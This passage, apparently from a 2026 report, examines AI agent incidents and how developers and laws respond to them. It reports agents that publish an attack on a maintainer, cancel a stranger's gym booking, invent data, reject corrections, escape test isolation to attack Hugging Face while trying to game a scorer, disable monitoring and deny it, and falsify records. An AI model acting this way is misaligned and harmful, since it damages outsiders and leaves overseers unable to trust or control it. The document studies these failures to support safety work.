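If she was right about compaction, testing for longer with the same inbox would not have helped. For example, if an agent can hold the text of 400 emails before it has to summarise, a test inbox with 100 emails will never trigger compaction, even in a year, but one with 1,000 would trigger it on the first day. The trial with two bakeries was too small in the same way.

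### Two weeks unnoticed?

The evidence for the second well-known story is much weaker. Sheth and colleagues write that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md file, and that its owner noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. They cite a guide to agent permissions from a site called CrewClaw. They name no owner and give no date, and the story can't be traced to a first-hand witness, so it is hearsay until somebody produces the file or the log.

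The account of an agent rewriting its own rules is hearsay, but it is plausible. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that OpenClaw had been updating all seven of its instruction and memory files without the user's involvement. It had developed a "strategic decision filter" for him by watching how he worked, and he was pleased with it. Sheth and colleagues also mention "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its own configuration without asking. OpenClaw's makers therefore designed it to let agents rewrite their own rules. It is doubtful that the new rules were unwelcome and that the owner took two weeks to notice them.

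To prevent this, an owner could make SOUL.md read-only and put the agent's notes in a separate file. That would take a minute, but the agent would lose the ability to improve its own rules, which is part of what attracts people to the program.

### Messages, insults and a gym

Yue lost her own emails, but other OpenClaw agents caused trouble for people who had never installed the program. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used his agent to send himself a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts, he told Bloomberg Law (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

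Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. When an agent offered a small improvement to the code, he turned it down. The agent then published an article accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, though it later backtracked, according to Tom's Hardware. BestHub reports that the agent's operator called the deployment a "social experiment" and had otherwise sent it only occasional short replies. But the operator had also given it a SOUL.md file with the lines "You are a god of scientific programming" and "Never back down". By this account, nobody ordered the attack, but the behaviour was not purely the agent's own, because a person had written its character.

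In August 2026, Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user a place at an Australian gym. The agent had discovered that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by successfully cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, then reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. The user gained, and the person who lost the place may never have learned why. As with the school cook, a developer would not have learned of the problem from users' complaints.

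### What OpenClaw's developers changed

Some of these failures now have partial remedies. The OpenClaw blog describes ClawScan, a security review of shared skills. A team from the Chinese company Tencent has joined the review. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software enforces user approvals for commands. If a command changes after a user approves it, the software blocks it. It also blocks a command when it can't identify exactly which file the command would execute.

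This is a better safeguard than Yue's because it doesn't depend on an instruction in the model's context, which compaction can erase. But it helps only owners who turn it on and read what they approve. Moltbook could fix its one database in an evening, but OpenClaw runs on people's own machines, so its developers can't fix every copy that quickly. Neither remedy addresses the gym case, where the flaw was in a third party's website and a stranger was harmed.

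### The AI Village

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, which is much smaller than Moltbook. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months. It began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day, and by December it had 11 working four hours a day. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and email, and all shared a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks. Anyone could watch live and read the agents' messages, memories and reasoning. Viewers could also talk to the agents until the organisers closed the chat to people partway through a contest to sell merchandise. The public record and the closed chat make it easier than on Moltbook to tell what the agents did by themselves.

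The agents achieved a fair amount, including raising 2,000 dollars for charity with people's help and later recruiting 39 participants for an experiment, though they forgot to include a control group. Their failures were more instructive, because a benchmark of short, separate tasks would probably have missed most of them. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group spent more than eight hours on it. The organisers also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Agents told outsiders other falsehoods without any sign of meaning to, and a monitor that looked only for expressed intentions would have missed these.

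Kozobarich's account of the Village in 2026 also describes agents rejecting corrections, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct agents during use. The agents had spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, they took the correction for an attempt to deceive them. In their own history of the Village, the agents later praised the decision to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". In another case, the agents voted one agent out of a game, and an organiser explained that it had suffered a real technical fault. The others let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the agent had lied about the fault.

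Some of these lessons came from mistakes that affected outsiders. While promoting a benefits checker and a game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partner charities or how many people used the game. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. More capable agents would have found the real ones, so it was partly luck that the harm was limited. Later, when the organisers asked for "acts of kindness", the agents sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom regarded them as spam. The organisers also had to step in to stop agents from misleading participants in an experiment the agents were running about payment and ethical approval.

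The organisers responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Village agents receive their basic instructions again at the start of every session, so a rule placed there should survive compaction better than Yue's did. But Kozobarich reports that during a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents had trouble reaching donors, partly because of this rule.

Tekofsky calls these events existence proofs. Each model had one copy and one memory, so a quirk may come from that copy's history rather than from the model. In a few comparisons, one agent working alone was usually about as effective as the whole group. This finding is useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy a group, and the organisers didn't need outsiders to discover it.

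### Which lessons needed the public?

| Failure | How it came to light | What could have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database | Wiz found the key within minutes of browsing | An ordinary security review |
| Unlimited registrations | Researchers tried it | The same review |
| The lost instruction | Yue connected her real inbox | A test inbox large enough to force compaction |
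| Boyd's 500 messages | He and his wife received them | A trial with a dummy address book |
| The attack on Shambaugh | The agent published it | Perhaps a trial in which a simulated maintainer rejects the agent's code |
| Invented claims in the Village's emails | The organisers discovered the emails | A long trial with simulated charities |
| The cancelled gym place | The agent told its user | Hard to say, since it depended on a fault in someone else's website |

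None of the first four required a public release. Wiz had already seen exposed keys repeatedly in AI-written software, so security professionals learned nothing new about them from Moltbook. Wiz takes a kinder view, describing security as an iterative process in which each repair reveals the next gap. Its timeline supports this, but the same people could have done the same rounds of repair before the launch, with no real email addresses in the database.

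It is less clear whether testing before release would have caught the cases in the middle of the table. A test with a stubborn maintainer is easy to design after an agent has attacked one, but harder to think of beforehand. According to Kozobarich, *Agents of Chaos* tested agents in realistic scenarios with suspicious messages and outside requests. In one scenario, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but both had relied on the same questionable evidence of identity and treated their agreement as independent confirmation. Tests like these can find hidden weaknesses without a public release if they are long and varied enough.

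Only real use could show how people would behave. Few would have guessed that 17,000 owners would account for 1.5 million agents within days, or that so many people would give a new, unreviewed program full access to their messages. A reviewer could have listed these as possibilities but not said how common they would be. Dasey argues most strongly for the value of such knowledge: "We needed this experiment, even if we didn't plan it." He would rather see agent societies develop in the open than inside companies, where nobody else can study them. But he also points out that some Moltbook agents had access to financial accounts, and that their decisions could affect people who had never agreed to take part. He also describes earlier experiments that had already shown that groups of agents develop behaviour nobody scripted, such as a simulated town in which 25 agents organised a Valentine's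 Day party.

Moltbook was badly designed as an experiment. If Schlicht had begun with 500 owners, allowed each of them five agents, and recorded whether a person or a schedule had triggered each post, researchers could have measured how much of the agents' behaviour was their own. The database fault would also have exposed 500 owners instead of 17,000. The cap would have hidden one real discovery, that people build fleets of agents when nothing stops them, but he could have found this out by raising the cap in steps.

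## How fast harm reaches outsiders, and how fast developers correct it

Raising Moltbook's cap in steps would have protected people only if someone had noticed each fault before the next step. A developer who learns from an accident can protect people from the next one, but to help those affected by the current one, the developer has to notice it and stop it before the damage is complete.

Suppose the mills keep 60 spare sacks of flour, and the bakeries' agents start buying 20 of them a day for no good reason. If an alarm goes off after one day and stopping the agents takes another, the school kitchen can still buy 20 sacks. If the developers read their records once a week, the spare flour runs out on the third day and they find out on the seventh. Let $D$ be the time until somebody detects the problem, $R$ the further time until the agents stop, and $T$ the time the agents need to do all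 the damage they can. Stopping them prevents some of the damage only if

$$D + R < T$$

If the developers act too late, they can still cap the agents' orders for the following month, but the school will already have gone without bread. During 2026, OpenAI and the organisations its agents reached published enough dates to estimate how quickly harm reached outsiders and how quickly developers corrected it in several real incidents.

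### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a very persistent research model that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

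METR, which measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered one another through a shared internal service and used it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. They handed out assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face.

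The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials for several of its services and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. They could already produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents attacked another company because of a check that didn't exist. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because, if METR is right, protecting the answers better would not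 have removed the agents' motive.

METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. Anderson adds that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. The attack is the best-documented case of real harm from a group of agents.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself by cutting the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who cites the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police and then announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

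The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so $T$ was about two days and $D$ was more than eight days. OpenAI's monitoring therefore did not help protect Hugging Face.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own chronology gives the dates:

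- **12 May.** An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents.
- **About 26 May.** An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test and find the message board, but the staff on call advise that they needn't stop the test.
- **4 July.** The agents' activity overloads the shared service, and it fails.
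- **5–6 July.** OpenAI finds that agents had taken over the service, shuts it down and rebuilds it.
- **7 July.** The hacking tests resume.
- **8 July.** Agents reach the internet again just after midnight and set up a new message board later that day.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the people who received it didn't regard agents messaging one another as a reason to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were. They needed a rule, agreed in advance, about what to do after such an alert, and a faster alert would not have helped them much.

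The delay also affected the agents. Training rewarded them when an unauthorised shortcut worked, so they became more likely to try it again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. The agents that set up the new message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. A developer that is slow to notice bad behaviour in training may therefore prolong the accident and also train the agent to behave worse.

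Even on 19 July, responders were slower than the agents. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, and just over an hour later they had full control of one of its machines. Responders began to remove them in the first hours of 20 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure".

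OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if the team had then stopped the test. But OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, knowing exactly what the monitor should look for.

### What the test conditions change

OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so for this test it deliberately disabled monitoring systems, as Anderson notes, and used models with reduced refusals. The test ran without the safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, although the general security tools that raised the alerts were still running.

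OpenAI has since run the same kind of test with the software and instructions it uses for customers. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs. The 700 attackers are therefore very weak evidence of how often a released agent would do the same. Few customers give an agent an impossible task and leave it to work for days. However, OpenAI reported these results itself, and a rate a hundred times lower produces just as many incidents once people start a hundred times as many sessions.

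METR's investigation has limits too. The researchers spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report discloses any important removal. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI replies that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors read.

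METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, so the dates of the alerts come only from OpenAI's own account. They are probably reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent the decision of 27 June, which reflects badly on it.

### Other tests that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also saw agents take actions that testers had not approved. This happened in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), with 19 such actions in all. At that rate, a tester who did only eight runs would see nothing wrong about half the time. In one case that Anderson describes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

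TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* mentions three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the public internet during security tests and entered real organisations' systems without permission. In some of the incidents at the two companies, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the outside world. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to be careful about outsiders, however well its developer has trained it to respect them.

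OpenAI's agents had also used an outside website as a message board, in what the company calls the "wiki incident". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without making it public, and the episode closely paralleled the events leading to the Hugging Face attack. Other developers could have looked for the same pattern in their own tests if OpenAI had told them about it.

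### Eighty-four days

The slowest correction followed an incident with a single agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the portal repeatedly blocked the model before it reached non-public files. OpenAI says these files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Australian officials said the agent had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not yet confirmed this.

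OpenAI discovered this around 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told Australia's cyber-security authority on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

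Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and texts made public in November, also finds delays on both sides. The government took 11 days to ask its first question, so a developer can't assume that an outsider will react at once to a warning. But OpenAI had already let 84 days pass before anyone in Canberra could react.

OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that in future the company would immediately notify anyone affected.

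The known harm was small, but OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for 54 days. The delay would have been the same if the agent had taken patients' records.

| Incident | Agents | Developer noticed after | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | One | About 54 days | OpenAI told the government after 84 days |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 700 | More than 8 days | OpenAI told Hugging Face a day later, a week after the attack had ended |
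| Training run, 20 September | One | About 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours |

### Which harms have left a record

Intrusion is the best documented kind of spillover, because both the developer and the victim keep logs. Data loss in ordinary use is also documented. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes how the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and entire databases without its users' consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than a log. The people who lost data were mostly users, but when a business loses its database, the loss may also harm customers who never chose to deal with an agent.

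Staff time is harder to measure because nobody has published the hours or the cost, but the victims clearly did much of the work. After the attack, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Australia set up a task force that drew on several agencies and began a separate forensic investigation.

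The slower spillovers have left far less evidence. Open-source maintainers can point to individual cases, such as the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh and the one that pressed a maintainer during the British tests. No one has counted how much total time maintainers now spend on agents, or how many have stopped accepting contributions from strangers.

Loss of trust is plausible but unmeasured. In an Australian survey from August 2026, 44% of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The public didn't yet know about the Medicare portal incident, so the survey can't show how it affected their opinion. There was a better sign of suspicion in November, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority all had technical failures and the US homeland security secretary passed on an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be to blame. IBTimes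 UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Even so, officials and companies had to spend time ruling agents out.

The worry that people will rely on agents too heavily to withdraw them is still a forecast, and none of these incidents provides evidence for or against it.

Slow harms make the condition $D + R < T$ much harder to check. $T$ may be years, but the developer gets no alert when a maintainer gives up or a citizen stops trusting a government website. A developer that measures its speed only by security alerts will miss these harms.

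### Did developers get faster?

OpenAI made large changes after the attack. On 25 July it stopped all work with the research model responsible. In August it announced halts in training that went further than its earlier pause of a long-running model. It also began to monitor the reasoning of agents in training and tests, and set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, a separate 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts when staff are notified.

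It is hard to judge whether this helped, because OpenAI has kept disclosing old incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure policy in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports another four a month later, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so the count may keep rising even if no new incidents occur. Only incidents that happened after the changes can show whether the changes worked.

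The first of these came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that OpenAI had meant to keep out of its reach. An alert came after about 15 minutes, compared with more than eight days in July. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the event, but it continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The two incidents are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI became much better at noticing incidents and was still slow to stop the runs involved.

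The agents first obtained confidential data at Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and within 26 minutes they had shared working credentials with one another. They first ran commands on its servers at 16:07. Stopping the agents two and a half hours after they first obtained data, at 07:08, would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but nine hours before they ran any commands on the servers. Hugging Face would still have had to change its passwords and keys, but it would have avoided most of the intrusion.

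That margin may shrink. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. This is an extreme forecast. But if agents complete an attack in two hours instead of two days, a response that would have been fast enough in July will come too late.

Later incidents suggest that agents may also interfere with the monitoring itself. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two cases from ordinary programming work inside OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra removed the monitoring from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol blocked automatic alerts to the safety team, citing an old instruction not to send messages. OpenAI does not yet know whether such behaviour is accidental or systematic. Each case involved one agent and no known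 harm to outsiders, but a developer that relies on fast alerts has to make sure agents can't switch them off.

Corrections can also cause new faults. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from attackers. Anthropic had already seen a similar side effect in its vending-machine tests.

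Finding the cause of misbehaviour takes much longer than stopping a training run. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses it. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that resumes training sooner is relying on an explanation it has only partly tested.

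Another gap is that OpenAI's disclosure policy puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", so the public may hear about them later than about incidents that stayed inside the company. Delaying publication is reasonable because criminals could exploit a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired. But that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim, which is what the Australian government needed most.

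### Harm before release

Most of these incidents happened during testing or training. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

Testing agents before deployment can itself harm outsiders. OpenAI was collecting evidence about its agents' dangerous abilities when they broke into Hugging Face. This complicates the case for showing safety before deployment, which assumes that a developer can collect the evidence before exposing outsiders. A rule that only demanded more tests of dangerous abilities would have led to more runs like OpenAI's. To protect outsiders, the rule would also have to cover the conditions of the tests and take effect before any agent receives tools that connect, even indirectly, to other people's systems.

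It is just as much a problem for people who want to learn from gradual release. They limit the danger by limiting the number of users, but a model with no users can still reach a government portal. OpenAI's released models also had safeguards that the tested ones lacked, so in one respect outsiders were better protected from the released models than from those being tested.

A more favourable reading is that the tests exposed weaknesses before criminals could use them. In the TechRadar article, an employee of a security company compares the tests to exercises in which firms hire people to attack their own systems. This view has some merit, because OpenAI reported flaws to the maker of the shared service its agents had used, which presumably helped that company's other customers. But firms that hire attackers agree to the attack beforehand and set limits, and Hugging Face had done neither.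 One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last one.

Harm also occurs in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents and suggests that most came from real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so the list reflects which companies publish incidents more than how often agents misbehave. The deleted databases are also examples of harm in real use. But most of the known cases outside testing involve single agents. The clearest evidence of groups of agents harming outsiders comes from Hugging Face and the German wiki.

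Developers could stage their tests as well as their releases, checking each batch of agents before launching the next. In the Hugging Face attack, agents found the message board on the evening of 8 July, and many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI had read the first batch's messages before launching more, it could have cancelled the later batches.

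## Who could require safety first, and who bears the cost

OpenAI could have cancelled the later batches because it controlled every agent in the test. Requiring safety before deployment takes someone who can demand evidence, refuse permission if the evidence is poor, and stop anyone who goes ahead anyway. The owner of a bakery chain can do this for her own agents, but ten unrelated bakeries whose agents come from different suppliers would have to agree on an authority or have a government appoint one.

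### Who can refuse

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by who can govern them. They ask how the ordinary work of testing agents, tracing failures, limiting permissions and intervening is affected at each tier.

| Task | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the group | The owner can assemble all the agents in a sandbox | Members can't inspect one another's agents, so they have to test jointly | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |
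| Tracing a failure | One log can cover every step | Each member holds part of the record | Many agents have no verifiable owner |
| Limiting permissions | The owner can change them at any time | A member can't take back a deal that another has accepted | The same, with no agreed way to settle disputes |
| Stopping the agents | One order can reach them all | The platform can suspend members or pause trading | Nobody can reach them all |

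An organisation that governs all its agents can require itself to make them safe before deployment. Reid and colleagues find that many agent systems never get beyond experiments, because the company's risk assessors won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. Companies usually respond by restricting what the agents may do until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it. Assessors could instead approve each plan an agent makes, or treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence about it over time, although nobody can hold a program accountable as they would an apprentice.

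A company may also be wrong about its tier. If it builds a service desk for human customers and one of them sends an OpenClaw agent, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern and has never tested.

Reid and colleagues use a purchase of computer hardware to show what changes when a transaction crosses organisations. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have required a second check before the sale or a cooling-off period after it. It could also require joint tests before admitting any agent, so it is well placed to make safety a condition of entry.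 However, a marketplace that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to admit agents early.

Nobody can run these controls on the open internet. The technical standards for digital identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so an agent that cheats can return under a new name. No operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried. A company can still give its own agents few tools and treat every outside agent as hostile, but this protects only the company.

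Payment networks may offer a partial solution. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase. A network could refuse payments from agents without a safety certificate, even across websites that share no other authority. This would cover purchases, but not the emails, posts and intrusions that have caused much of the known harm.

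Reid and colleagues also point out that an organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, whatever those agents can do. A government could attach conditions to that choice, for example by requiring proof of ownership and a working shutdown before a company connects its agents to strangers. Private owners would be harder to regulate, because they approve their own use of programs such as OpenClaw, with no risk department to consult. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they warn that shared identities and circuit breakers are cheaper to build now and may be impossible to add once many agents are running. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it is a good reason to build these controls before anyone knows exactly which failures they will have to stop.

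### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safety before deployment. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and border control, a provider must check that its system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must monitor it afterwards. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses and to August 2028 for safety components in products, so that technical standards would be ready first. De Smedt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the political agreement behind the change also gave member states until August 2027 to set up official sandboxes for testing.

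The delay gives companies a reason to release early, because systems already in service on those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether an agent that rewrites its own instructions has changed its design.

The Act can cover a group of agents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 that treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. The same applies to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't escape the rules by dividing a hiring decision among three agents. But the guidelines address groups that somebody has designed, and the run on flour can happen without anyone designing it. The flour market would fall outside the rules because buying flour isn't a high-risk use and the ten bakeries' agents serve no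 combined purpose.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

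None of this requires the state's approval, so a developer has to disclose what it did about safety but doesn't have to pass a test. But the Act covers more than a rule about public release would, because large developers must also regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Several of OpenAI's incidents began during internal use.

The Act's definitions fit a single model better than a population of agents. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from "a single incident involving a frontier model". A thousand copies of one model that attacked a hospital network together could meet this definition. The definition would be much harder to apply to losses that built up over a year among agents running on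 five companies' models. There might be no single incident. The Act also excludes harm to which a developer's model didn't materially contribute, and each developer could argue that this exclusion applied to its model.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to those of California, where large developers must already publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Illinois adds independent compliance audits. An auditor could discover that a developer broke a promise to test agents in groups, but probably wouldn't catch the missing tests if the developer had never promised them.

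There is still no comprehensive federal law. In June, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have made large developers disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also set penalties of up to a million dollars per violation per day, but would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. In July they introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed changing the bill to preserve stricter state laws. The bill applies only to developers that train models above the computing threshold that New York uses,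 so it would not cover a platform that connected thousands of agents built on smaller models.

Some proposals go further. In May, the US administration was reportedly considering requiring government clearance before certain frontier models are released. One of its economic advisers compared this to the approval of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Drug regulators approve one medicine at a time and learn about some dangerous combinations only from later reports. Clearing models one at a time could leave a similar gap, and agents are likely to interact in far more combinations than drugs do.

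*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions help a regulator learn from incidents, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Promises and safety cases

Companies have made their own commitments, but they can withdraw them. Anthropic's policy of February 2026, for example, dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Under New York's new law, a large developer will face penalties if it doesn't follow its published framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. Developers may therefore promise less, since they will face penalties for breaking a commitment but can withdraw one by explaining why.

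The White House accord on AI that leading developers signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. It can reassure each company that its rivals have accepted similar commitments, but it gives them no power over companies that have not signed, and outsiders cannot enforce it.

OpenAI proposed in the same month that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long used them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each one, and lists the argument's assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge any part of it.

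For the flour market, the main claim might be that purchasing agents won't leave the school without flour during the next three months. Three smaller claims could support it:

- A cap on total orders always leaves 20 sacks for other customers. The evidence would be a trial in which the agents try to get round the cap.
- A monitor detects orders under false names within a day. The evidence would be the results of planted false orders.
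- The operator can withdraw every agent before the spare flour runs out. The evidence would be a timed rehearsal.

All three assume that the operator knows which agents are in the market. A bakery chain can easily show this for its own agents, and a trading platform can show it if it checks every member's identity. On the open internet the assumption is false, so an honest developer couldn't complete the argument. Safety cases have an advantage over a list of tests here, because a developer might pass every test without anyone noticing that the tests covered the wrong group of agents.

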